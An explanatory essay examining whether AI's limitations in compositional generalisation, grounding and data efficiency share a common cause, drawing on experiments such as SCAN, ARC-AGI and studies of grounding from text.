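# Do AI's limitations in generalisation, grounding and data efficiency share a common cause?

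## The three limitations and what sharing a cause would mean

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) often make three complaints about systems such as the large language models behind today's chatbots: they are poor at recombining what they have learned, they have no contact with the physical world that their words describe, and they need far more data than a person does to reach comparable skill. Each complaint has its own literature and its own tests, yet writers often treat the three as if they had one cause. If they do, a single advance could ease all of them, but if they merely occur in the same systems, fixing one will do nothing for the others.

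Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of separately learned parts. A person who knows "red circle" and "blue square" can recognise a blue circle without further teaching. Grounding is a connection, through perception, action or both, between a system's symbols and what they stand for. Burning a finger on a stove grounds the word "hot", whereas reading definitions only connects it to other words. Data efficiency (also "sample efficiency") is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, an example from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

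### How a large language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers split text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After "the cat sat on the", it gives a probability to "mat", "floor" and every other token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, works out how each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each connection slightly to make the correct token more probable. Pretraining repeats this process over a very large body of text, and now often images too. Later stages use less data and aim at particular skills. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts a problem, a program or a person grades the attempt,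 and the training algorithm uses the grade to adjust the connections again.

No amount of training data fully determines how a learner will handle new cases. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language taken from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Its 10 names and 10 predicates give 100 possible sentences of the form "a is F". One learner works out what each of the 20 words means and how to combine them, while another memorises the meaning of each sentence separately. Nobody could tell the two apart by testing them on those 100 sentences. But if a new name, z, is introduced in the sentence "z is F", only the first learner can work out what "z is G" means.

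A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one explanation of its data over others that fit equally well. The sentence "z is G" is out-of-distribution for both learners, meaning it differs from their training data in a way that matters to the task. Each learner's inductive bias determines how it handles that sentence.

The toy language also shows why someone might suspect a link between poor recombination and the need for a lot of data. If the language had 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, a learner with the rule would need to learn only 2,000 words, while a memoriser would need to learn a million sentences. The two limitations are therefore hard to tell apart in this language.

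### Where the complaints began

The complaint about recombination began as an argument about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a neural network of the kind then in fashion. Their evidence was systematicity, which means that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller who had memorised a phrase book could easily understand one but not the other, because one can learn any page of the book without the rest.

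Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that systematicity is to be expected if sentences have parts joined by one rule, but would be a mystery if each sentence were an unanalysed whole. Thought is also systematic, so they conclude that thoughts must have parts too. Since the networks of the day worked without such parts, they conclude that the mind cannot be one of those networks. They did allow that a network might serve as the hardware for a system with proper parts, so their complaint is narrower than its reputation. A network may well recombine parts, but nothing in its basic design guarantees that it will.

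Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised a different problem by describing someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never arrives at a meaning. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a remark that is more troubling now that companies train models on something close to that. He proposed tying elementary names to perception first and then combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes by sight, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

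The zebra example involves all three abilities. Perception grounds "horse" and "stripes", and recombination joins them, so the learner needs no examples of zebras. Without either the grounding or the recombination, the learner would need to be shown some.

Harnad, however, was criticising symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and not the neural networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. Symbolic programs recombine symbols flawlessly but have no link to the things the symbols name. Harnad thought neural networks could supply that link, because they learn to attach names to sensory input, but that they lacked composition. The complaints about recombination and grounding were therefore aimed at machines with opposite strengths. This is a good reason to doubt that recombination and grounding logically require each other. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the two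 limitations share a cause in present systems, because Harnad compared designs in theory and measured nothing. A language model trained only on text is open to both complaints, because it is a neural network and its data are all symbols.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) most clearly added the need for data to the list. It compared a network with a professional gamer on the old video game Frostbite. The network had about 924 hours of play and the gamer about two, yet the network reached less than a tenth of the human level. Later versions reached 96% of the gamer's score, but only after far more play than a person needs. Lake and colleagues also judged that just changing the colour of the objects would wreck the network's performance unless engineers retrained it.

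They traced this to several missing ingredients of human learning rather than one: an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models, compositionality, and learning-to-learn, which is the use of earlier learning to speed up later learning. But they also suggested that compositionality and learning-to-learn make fast learning possible, which amounts to claiming that one limitation produces another.

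Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that vocabulary is like a phrase book, since learning "cat" doesn't teach anyone the expression "deciduous conifer". If so, a learner that became perfect at recombining words wouldn't need to see every sentence, but it would still need almost as many examples of each word as before. Yet children also learn words quickly, and may largely grasp the concept of a hairbrush or a pineapple from only a few examples. Lake and colleagues explain this by arguing that concepts have parts too. A person who sees an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle recognises its wheels, platform, post and handlebars from scooters and unicycles. This explanation seems right for vehicles, but less obviously so for a child's first concepts, when the child has few familiar parts to reuse.

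The question is still open among people who build these systems. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel split this claim into two problems, why models need so much data and why it is so hard to teach them what we want, and wondered whether they were related.

### Four ways the limitations could be connected

The simplest possibility is a common cause, meaning one deficit that produces two or more of the limitations. Removing it would ease each limitation it produces. For example, if networks failed to divide the world into separate objects, that failure alone might make them misjudge new arrangements of objects, mispredict what happens when objects collide, and need extra examples of everything.

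In a chain, one limitation produces another. Lake and colleagues propose one such chain, in which compositionality enables fast learning. Another is the idea that ungrounded words are hard to recombine sensibly. The direction of a chain matters because working on the later limitation will not fix the earlier one.

The three limitations may also have separate causes. Models might be bad at recombining what they know because of how they store it, lack grounding because their data are text, and need so much data because they start without what evolution gave people. All three would then appear in the same models only because engineers build most models in the same way.

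Finally, two of the limitations may be one limitation with two names. The memoriser in the toy language fails a test of recombination and also needs an example of every sentence, but these are a single fact about it, which the two tests measure in different units. Calling that fact a common cause would overstate what anyone had discovered.

### Telling them apart

Three kinds of evidence can help determine whether the limitations share a cause. In an intervention test, researchers repair one limitation and measure whether the others improve. Joint variation means that the limitations tend to be mild or severe together across many systems. A dissociation is a case where a system has one limitation but not another.

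| Structure | Intervention test | Joint variation | Dissociations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All improve if the repair removes the deficit; only the target improves if the repair works around it | Limitations rise and fall together, even among systems of equal size | Rare, and each needs a special explanation |
| Chain, in which A produces B | Repairing A eases B; repairing B leaves A as it was | Limitations rise and fall together | B without A is possible; A without B should not occur |
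| Separate causes | Only the target improves | No link among systems of equal size | Frequent, in every direction |
| One limitation under two names | Both improve, whatever the repair | Scores agree, apart from measurement error | None, apart from faults in a test |

A hypothetical example shows how the table works. A model scores 40 out of 100 on new combinations and 50 out of 100 on questions about how physical objects will behave, and it needs 1,000 practice rounds to learn a new card game. Engineers then redesign the network without changing its size or training data. The score on new combinations rises to 80 and the model learns the card game in 300 rounds, but its score on physical questions stays at 50.

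Recombination and data efficiency changed together, which counts against separate causes for that pair. The engineers then return to the original model and try to improve its data efficiency another way, by first training it on 200 other card games. It now learns the new game in 300 rounds but still scores 40 on new combinations. Data efficiency improved without recombination, so the two are distinct limitations. Both results fit a causal chain in which poor recombination makes the model need more data. They fit a common cause only if practice on the other games compensated for the underlying deficit without removing it.

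A rival firm's model then scores 85 on new combinations but still needs 900 rounds. The chain allows B without A, so this result is consistent with it, but the case suggests that the need for so much data has a second source.

Grounding does not seem to share a cause with the other two limitations here, but the redesign alone cannot establish this. If weak grounding had caused the poor recombination, repairing recombination would also have left the physical score at 50. Testing that possibility requires training the original model with a camera and a robot arm until its physical score rises, then checking whether its other scores change.

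Real experiments are harder to interpret. Adding a camera gives a model more data as well as more contact with the world, so an improvement could come from either. And if an intervention reduces one limitation but not the others, that doesn't necessarily rule out a common cause, because the intervention may have treated only a symptom. For example, researchers can raise a recombination score by adding the missing combinations to the training data, but there is no reason to expect this to reduce the other limitations.

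Grounding is also hard to test because it is a relation between symbols and things, and tests can only score the performance that should follow from it. Harnad accepted that engineers would have no reason to demand grounding if ungrounded symbols delivered all the performance they wanted. A good score on questions about the physical world is therefore evidence that a limitation has eased, but weaker evidence that the system has acquired grounding.

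### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Scores from a hundred models would very probably rise together, but that would prove little about a common cause, so it could not replace the interventions. Sutskever remarked to Patel that more pretraining makes a model better at everything, more or less uniformly. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 30, 50 and 70 on recombination and 35, 55 and 75 on physical questions. The correlation is perfect, and it would be just as perfect if the two limitations had nothing in common except that both shrink with size. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, even though height does not affect vocabulary. It is more informative to compare models of similar size and training, and check whether a model that is unusually good at recombination for its size is also unusually good at tasks that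 test the other two limitations.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Sutskever suspects that teams designing reinforcement learning tasks take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests they want their model to do well on. If he is right, one score can rise sharply without any change in the underlying deficit, and this will look like a dissociation.

The three limitations could be grouped by cause in five ways: all three share a cause, each has its own, or any two share one while the third is separate. But a single limitation can also have several causes, in proportions that differ from skill to skill. Sutskever thinks there is a strong case that evolution gave people a lot that helps with vision and movement, but probably not with mathematics and coding, which are too recent. If he is right, evolution is part of the reason a robot needs so much more practice than a child,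 but probably not part of the reason a language model needs so much more practice than an algebra student.

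## How compositional generalisation fails, and what improves it

Researchers test compositional generalisation by keeping some combinations of features out of a learner's training data. For example, three colours and three shapes make nine combinations. Researchers might train a network on pictures of six combinations that together include every colour and shape, then compare its accuracy on new pictures of those six with its accuracy on the three it has not seen. If blue circles are held out, the network has still seen other blue shapes and circles in other colours, so its errors on blue circles cannot be explained by its never having seen the colour or the shape.

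The result depends heavily on which combinations researchers hold out, and that choice accounts for much of the disagreement about neural networks.

### A verb the network could not use

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built the best-known test of this kind, a toy language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk". They tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation.

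When Lake and Baroni held out a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the held-out commands right. Training on just 4% of all commands still gave about 93% accuracy. They then trained networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of construction. The best accuracy on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

The network's internal activity suggests that what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump" because it represented the two words differently. Its representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other. Lake and Baroni admitted that this might be a harsh test, because the network had little evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 different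 commands added, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Here, as for a learner that memorises whole sentences, poor recombination and the need for data are the same problem. Lake and Baroni also suggested that poor recombination contributes to the need for very large training sets in neural networks in general. Their evidence was thin, as it came from one invented adjective in a small English-to-French translator. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its translation, the network correctly translated one of eight other sentences containing "daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", a word it had seen in 80 constructions.

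*-CFQ* (2020) ran a similar test on translating questions into database queries. It found that more training data kept helping with unfamiliar combinations, but they stayed difficult at every training size.

### Practice at recombining

Six years later the same two researchers solved the "jump" problem with a standard network by changing its training. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) trained the network on a different small language in each of 100,000 episodes, instead of on one language with fixed meanings. In each episode, the network received some example commands with their outputs, then had to produce the outputs of new commands. Because the words changed meaning every time, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to work out their meanings from the examples and combine them. The network was a transformer,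 the design behind today's language models, but a tiny one with about 1.4 million adjustable connections.

The researchers compared the network with 25 people, who had to learn an invented language. Its outputs were rows of coloured circles. "Dax" meant red, "lug" meant blue, and "fep" meant three circles of the colour before it, so "dax fep" was three red circles. "Kiki" swapped whatever was on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" was a blue circle, then a red one. After 14 examples, people gave the correct output for 80.7% of new commands and the network for 82.4%. When the correct output was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%.

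Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-style mistakes into the network's training answers, at roughly the rate people made them, so the close match between people and the network is less impressive than it looks. The best of ten training runs produced a network that scored perfectly when it always gave its most probable answer, which is a better sign of what the method can do.

They also applied the method to SCAN, by shuffling the meanings of the words between episodes.

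| Held-out SCAN commands | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Transformer with practice at recombining, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" in combination with other words | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% | 0% |

The bottom row shows why recombination should not be treated as a single skill that a network either has or lacks. Practice with new words in familiar kinds of command did not help with longer outputs. The pattern was the same on COGS, a test in which the network turns English sentences into logical formulas. The error rate was 0.87% on new words and word combinations, but 100% on three kinds of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni concluded that practice helps a standard network only when it makes the new problem resemble the practised ones.

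The 2023 result fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that nothing in a network's basic design guarantees systematicity, since a standard design lacked it after ordinary training and acquired it after different training. The result also counts against the idea that poor recombination comes from a lack of grounding, at least in toy languages. The network reached human scores even though it perceived nothing and processed "red" as just another symbol.

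### More data, or more varied data

The usual remedy for commercial language models is scale, meaning a larger network and more data, rather than training mainly on invented toy languages. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether scale helps.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained an image-recognition network from scratch on pictures with two labelled properties, such as a digit and its colour. When each property had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen ones. In every set of pictures, the network still recognised at least one property fairly well, with a drop of only 3 to 17%. This would be expected if the network used the easy property as a clue to the hard one. For example, if every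 seven in training was red or green, it would treat blue as evidence that a digit is not a seven.

Uselis and colleagues then gave the network up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, but accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower than on familiar ones. Training on more of the possible combinations did help. When training covered between a quarter and three-quarters of them, accuracy on the rest reached 60 to 80%. Above three-quarters, it passed 90% on most of the picture sets.

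Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using mathematical tasks rather than pictures. Each task was a small network made by adding together a few tables of numbers from a fixed stock, and the learner had to predict that network's outputs. Even sixteen tables, taken three at a time, give 560 combinations. The learner was a plain network with no built-in mechanism for combining components, yet it predicted the held-out tasks almost perfectly once it was large enough and had been trained on enough different tasks. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks, so its success did not depend on training on nearly all of them.

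Most of the disagreement over whether more data helps arises because "more data" can mean two things. Suppose a photographer has pictures of 20 of the 100 possible pairings of ten colours and ten shapes. She can take a thousand more pictures of each of those 20 pairings, or photograph 40 new pairings. Uselis and colleagues call the first "scale" and the second "diversity", and find that only diversity helps much. Redhardt and colleagues scale up their data by adding new tasks, which increases diversity.

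The experiment that quadrupled the pictures is also limited because it used only three of the nine combinations, so each colour appeared with exactly one shape. If every red thing is a square and every square is red, a learner cannot tell whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape, however many more pictures it sees. Redhardt and colleagues identify this kind of gap as a cause of failure in their own setting, where generalisation suffers if some group of components never appears with the rest. The experiment therefore shows that more pictures cannot make up for missing variety, but it gives little evidence about whether they would help a learner whose data were already varied.

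Some of the disagreement is real, though. The network trained on six of the nine combinations saw each colour with two shapes and still did badly. One likely reason is that three colours and three shapes are too few for training to favour a general rule, since results in both studies improve as the number of parts grows. Another is that Redhardt and colleagues' learner could recover the components from a description of each task, even when the description was scrambled, whereas the image network had to extract colour and shape from pixels.

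A larger network does not help by itself. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses visual puzzles to test recombination, tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim by training networks with 1, 5 and 25 million adjustable connections, and found that the larger ones were not significantly better on unseen combinations. But each network trained on 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues claimed a benefit from size only where there was enough data. Even the largest network was also very small compared with language models.

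It is hard to ensure that real-world training data is varied enough. Redhardt and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true components of such data, so nobody can check that a training set covers them. They also found that components that appear only rarely noticeably harm generalisation. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective pairings never occur in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a plausible pairing that is rare or absent. Networks pretrained on large image collections did better than those Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch, but still fell short on unfamiliar combinations.

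The image experiments are a second reason to treat recombination and grounding separately. These networks had perceptual input, which the 2023 language network lacked, but they were worse at recombination than it was.

### Tests that are easier than they look

All of these experiments controlled what the network had seen, which is nearly impossible with a large language model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that this undermines the usual test, because a combination that researchers hold out may already have appeared in the pretraining data and the model may be answering from memory. Their argument doesn't establish how often this happens, and the gaps in LAION-400M suggest that even huge datasets leave many combinations unseen. The problem also applies only to good scores, since leakage can't explain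 bad ones.

Xu and colleagues instead hold out no examples. They show a model all 16 examples of a small puzzle, in which each letter of a four-letter string controls four cells of a 4-by-4 grid, and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. A model that has found the structure can write a short program with one rule for each letter, while a model that hasn't must list the examples one by one. The score runs from 0 for a bare list to 100 for the shortest set of rules, with deductions for errors.

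OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57.1 when each controlled a square block, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for cells chosen at random. The structure is equally simple in all four cases, and only the layout becomes less familiar. In the random case, the model's Python programs were almost free of errors but nearly as long as a full list of the examples, much like the memoriser's solution in Russin and colleagues' toy language. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers, scored zero on all four layouts.

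Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found another way a test can be too easy, even if nothing has leaked. They trained small transformers to apply chains of simple functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters and another picks the most frequent one. Applied to "banana", these two functions give "a" in either order. The two chains look different but always produce the same output, so a network that has learned one will pass a test on the other without combining anything.

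When Pruthi and colleagues removed such twins from the test, the accuracy of the networks trained only on final answers fell sharply. On one set of functions, where every chain did something new, they scored 0%, even for chains of just two functions. On a second set, accuracy was 4% when no test chain had a twin in training and 70% when all of them did. The effect also appeared when the researchers further trained Llama 3-8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially if the extra training included differently written programs for the same functions, and barely otherwise. They don't claim that twins explain the whole difference, since they couldn't control everything else about real programs. Still, in some published successes at recombination, the model was probably recognising an old function in a new form.

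### Working in steps

In the same study, Pruthi and colleagues trained other networks to write out the result of each function in the chain before going on to the next. On new chains of the same length, these networks were close to perfect, even on the functions where the direct networks had scored 0%. A network that works in steps applies one familiar function at a time to a string that is already written out, so it never has to produce a whole new function at once.

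Today's reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, so the collapse of the networks that answered directly probably overstates these models' difficulties. But even with intermediate steps, accuracy fell when functions appeared in positions they had rarely occupied in training, and when the chains became much longer or shorter.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, extend this idea by moving much of the combining out of the network. A harness is the program that surrounds a language model, controls what text the model sees and carries out its instructions. In an ordinary harness, the model rereads its whole history before each action, and that history grows until it is unlike anything in the model's training. In the harness they favour, a long document stays in the program's memory, and the model writes code that cuts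 it into pieces and calls a fresh copy of the model on each piece. Each copy then sees a short, familiar problem, even if the overall task is new.

Researchers trained a language model on short tasks, with and without a harness, and then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, the model scored about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. Without it, the model did not, although it often scored higher during training. The harness also helped when the subject changed but the method of dividing the work stayed the same, for instance when the task changed from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding mathematical problems with a similar structure.

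This is enough for a user who only cares that the long task gets done. For the common-cause question, it looks more like a workaround, because ordinary computer code does part of the recombining, which code has always done well. Such an improvement gives little reason to expect that the network itself will need less data or be better grounded.

The benefit also shrank when the new tasks split into parts differently from the practised ones. On eight harder sets of tasks, training on the short tasks raised a newer model's average score in the harness only from 46.1 to 48.5. To reach 58.5, Zhang and colleagues had to build artificial exercises around a suitable way of splitting each kind of task. Lake and Baroni found much the same limit, with practice transferring to problems that resembled it.

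### Inferring a new rule: the ARC-AGI tests

In SCAN the rules stay the same and only the combinations change. ARC-AGI puzzles are harder in that respect, because each has its own rule. A typical puzzle in the first two versions shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out what changed and apply the same change to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot beside it. Shapes, colours and containment are familiar concepts, but the solver has to infer from those few examples how the rule combines them.

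In May 2025 the best models scored about 3% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 the best scores passed 90%. It is now hard to argue that language models cannot infer an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, but it is less clear how they learned to do so. Although the test puzzles are hidden, a company could train its models on thousands of similar ones, which would be Lake and Baroni's method on a larger scale. If that is the explanation, the ability is real but may not extend far beyond puzzles of this type. The higher scores also do not show whether models became more data-efficient in general.

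ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal as well as the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness the foundation uses for every company's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

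The same model produced both figures, so the 37-point difference comes from the setup around it. The lower figure is the right one for comparing companies. The higher one shows that the model can solve nearly all of these games if something helps it keep track of its earlier findings, which fits Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis that a long and unfamiliar history causes much of the difficulty.

### What is left in late 2026

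Some of the most quoted failures are out of date. The 1.2% score on "jump" came from a superseded design with ordinary training, and a tiny transformer has since got almost all of the same commands right. Xu and colleagues published their low scores recently, but they tested models from the period when 3% was a leading score on ARC-AGI-2. Their results are therefore a poor guide to current models, though their method remains useful.

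The evidence is better for three difficulties. Networks still do badly when they must work out a new combination in one pass, without intermediate steps. They also do worse with parts that were rare in training, and with parts that appeared only in certain positions. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small networks, so it is uncertain how large these difficulties are in the largest current models.

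The third difficulty is completing long, multi-step work, which Zhang and colleagues measured directly in a 2026 model. They picked 87 tasks that their specially trained model of 27 billion connections solved 97.5% of the time when given one at a time. Then they gave it four of these in a row, allowing two attempts at each and unlocking the next task only after a correct answer. If doing one task had no effect on the next, the model should have finished all four about 90% of the time, even with a single attempt at each. It finished all four 55.2% of the time. The gap may be slightly exaggerated because they chose tasks the model had already done well on, but that could hardly account for 35 points.

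Hinting that the model could hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered its score to 47.2%. Training it on examples of how to do this raised the score to 77.5%. The model could already solve the individual tasks but had lacked practice in dividing up the sequence.

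## What grounding a model trained on text lacks

"Grounding" covers at least three things, and a system can have one without the others. For the word "coconut", reference is the fact that the word picks out coconuts and not mangoes. Sensorimotor knowledge is knowing how a coconut looks, feels and handles. Physical prediction is working out what happens next, for instance that a coconut may crack if it falls on a rock but probably won't if it falls on sand.

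A model trained only on text, a model that also takes images, and a robot differ in how much of each they have.

| | Text-only model | Image-and-text model | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Disputed: it depends on whether a word's history is enough | Disputed on the same grounds, but the model can also find a coconut in a photograph | Disputed on the same grounds, but the robot can also find a real coconut |
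| Sensorimotor knowledge | What people have written about how things look and feel | Also how things look in pictures | Also what its own cameras and joints register, and touch if it has the sensors |
| Physical prediction | Can describe outcomes in words | Can also describe what will happen in a pictured scene | Has to act on its predictions, so far in a narrow range of tasks |

### The octopus on the telegraph line

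The best-known argument that text cannot supply grounding is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what the speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A model that only predicts text is trained only on form, and they conclude that no amount of text will teach it the intent.

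In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing either island, gradually learns to predict what each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only send back vague praise, because that reply followed similar messages in the past. When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

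It is hard to dispute that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The prediction that its replies would give it away now looks weaker. Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give much more sensible advice, though they learned mostly from text.

Bender and Koller based their prediction on the fact that people constantly talk about new situations, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But this assumes that the octopus, like the memoriser in the toy language, cannot recombine what it has learned. An octopus that could combine what it had read about sticks, bears and sharp points might give good advice without ever having seen any of them. Part of the case against ungrounded models therefore rests on poor recombination, which is a separate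 limitation from lack of grounding.

### What a proof can and cannot establish

Bender and Koller also imagined a model that reads every Java program on the website GitHub but never sees one run. They argued that it could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that programmers also write unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right result and so reveal what it does. Bender and Koller agreed, but counted the tests as partial grounding.

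In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked whether checks of this kind would be enough to learn meaning, even with unlimited data. Their hypothetical learner can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is enough in plain arithmetic, where an expression has the same value wherever it appears. To interpret "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, perhaps "8". Every other expression equal to eight leads to the same string, so the string can stand in for the meaning.

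The method fails when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number. A program names a number and prints whether that number is less than the hidden one. In one of the languages the hidden number is infinite, so the answer is always "true". Suppose a learner has asked about every number up to 1,000 and the answer was always "true". The hidden number could be 1,001 or infinite, and while the answers are still "true", no number of further questions can rule out a larger finite number.

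This gives Bender and Koller less support than it seems to. A learner that ran the programs for every number up to 1,000 would see the same answers and be equally unable to find the hidden number, so the obstacle is finite evidence rather than a lack of contact with the world. Merrill and colleagues also require the learner never to make a mistake. They note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find the hidden one by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They suspect that natural language is even harder than code, but say they have proved nothing about it.

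### Reference may be cheap

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. Their main example is "postage stamp". People can imagine stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or only available online. Nobody has encountered all of these, so the things themselves cannot fix the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think the concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery, and text is full of those relations. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but not all of it.

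Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but argue that a model's words may already refer. They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, they refer to nobody. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model learned the name from the same community's writing, so its word may refer to Peano too.

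Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to that community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that a word's history matters but doubts that speakers' intentions are irrelevant. At the other extreme, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which continue a passage using counts of short word sequences, produce meaningful text. Like the philosophers, language-processing researchers are divided. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

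This dispute has limited bearing on whether the three limitations share a cause. Mandelkern and Linzen borrow another example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about "water" and use the word in the same way, yet it refers to different substances. If that is right, reference can change without any change in what a speaker can do, so a lack of reference in this sense cannot explain why a model recombines poorly or needs so much data. Only grounding in the sense of sensorimotor knowledge or physical prediction could share a cause with the other two limitations.

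### How much of perception is already in text

Text contains a lot of information about how things look. Colours can be arranged by similarity, with orange between red and yellow, and pink closer to red than to green. Piantadosi and Hill cite *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that a model trained only on text recovers key parts of this arrangement. They also cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that a few examples linking words to real colours are enough to align a language model's arrangement with the real one. Similarly, a person with an accurate street plan who doesn't know which way is north needs only one or two landmarks to orient it.

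The evidence on space is less encouraging. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2026), in *Will AI's "next must-win territory" give birth to human intelligence?*, describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on records of New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes between two points, but did very badly when it had to make an unusual detour. The journeys contained plenty of information about the street layout, but the model had not turned that information into a usable map.

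Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They had observed that vision and language models represent things more similarly as they get larger, and proposed that all such models are approaching one shared representation of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the idea with images and text as two projections of a single underlying reality. If the hypothesis is right, it hardly matters whether a model learns from text or pictures, and scale alone will close much of the grounding gap.

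More recent evidence supports a weaker version. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the link between a language model's strength and its alignment with vision models is weaker for newer models and tests. The two kinds of model also differ on details. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may pick out another car in the same pose as the closest match, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car in any pose. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, whose connections are random, resembled one another more than trained ones did, so some of the similarity between models must come from their shared design. This study compared language models only with each other, so it provides little evidence about whether they converge with vision models.

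Two other studies seem to contradict each other. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear transformation can align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they do not expect larger models to remove it. But *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that a rotation, which is a linear transformation, roughly maps a text-only model's representations onto those of an image-and-text model, even for words not used to fit the rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from the text-only model, rotated it and added it to the image-and-text model's representation of one region of an image, that model named a different object in the region.

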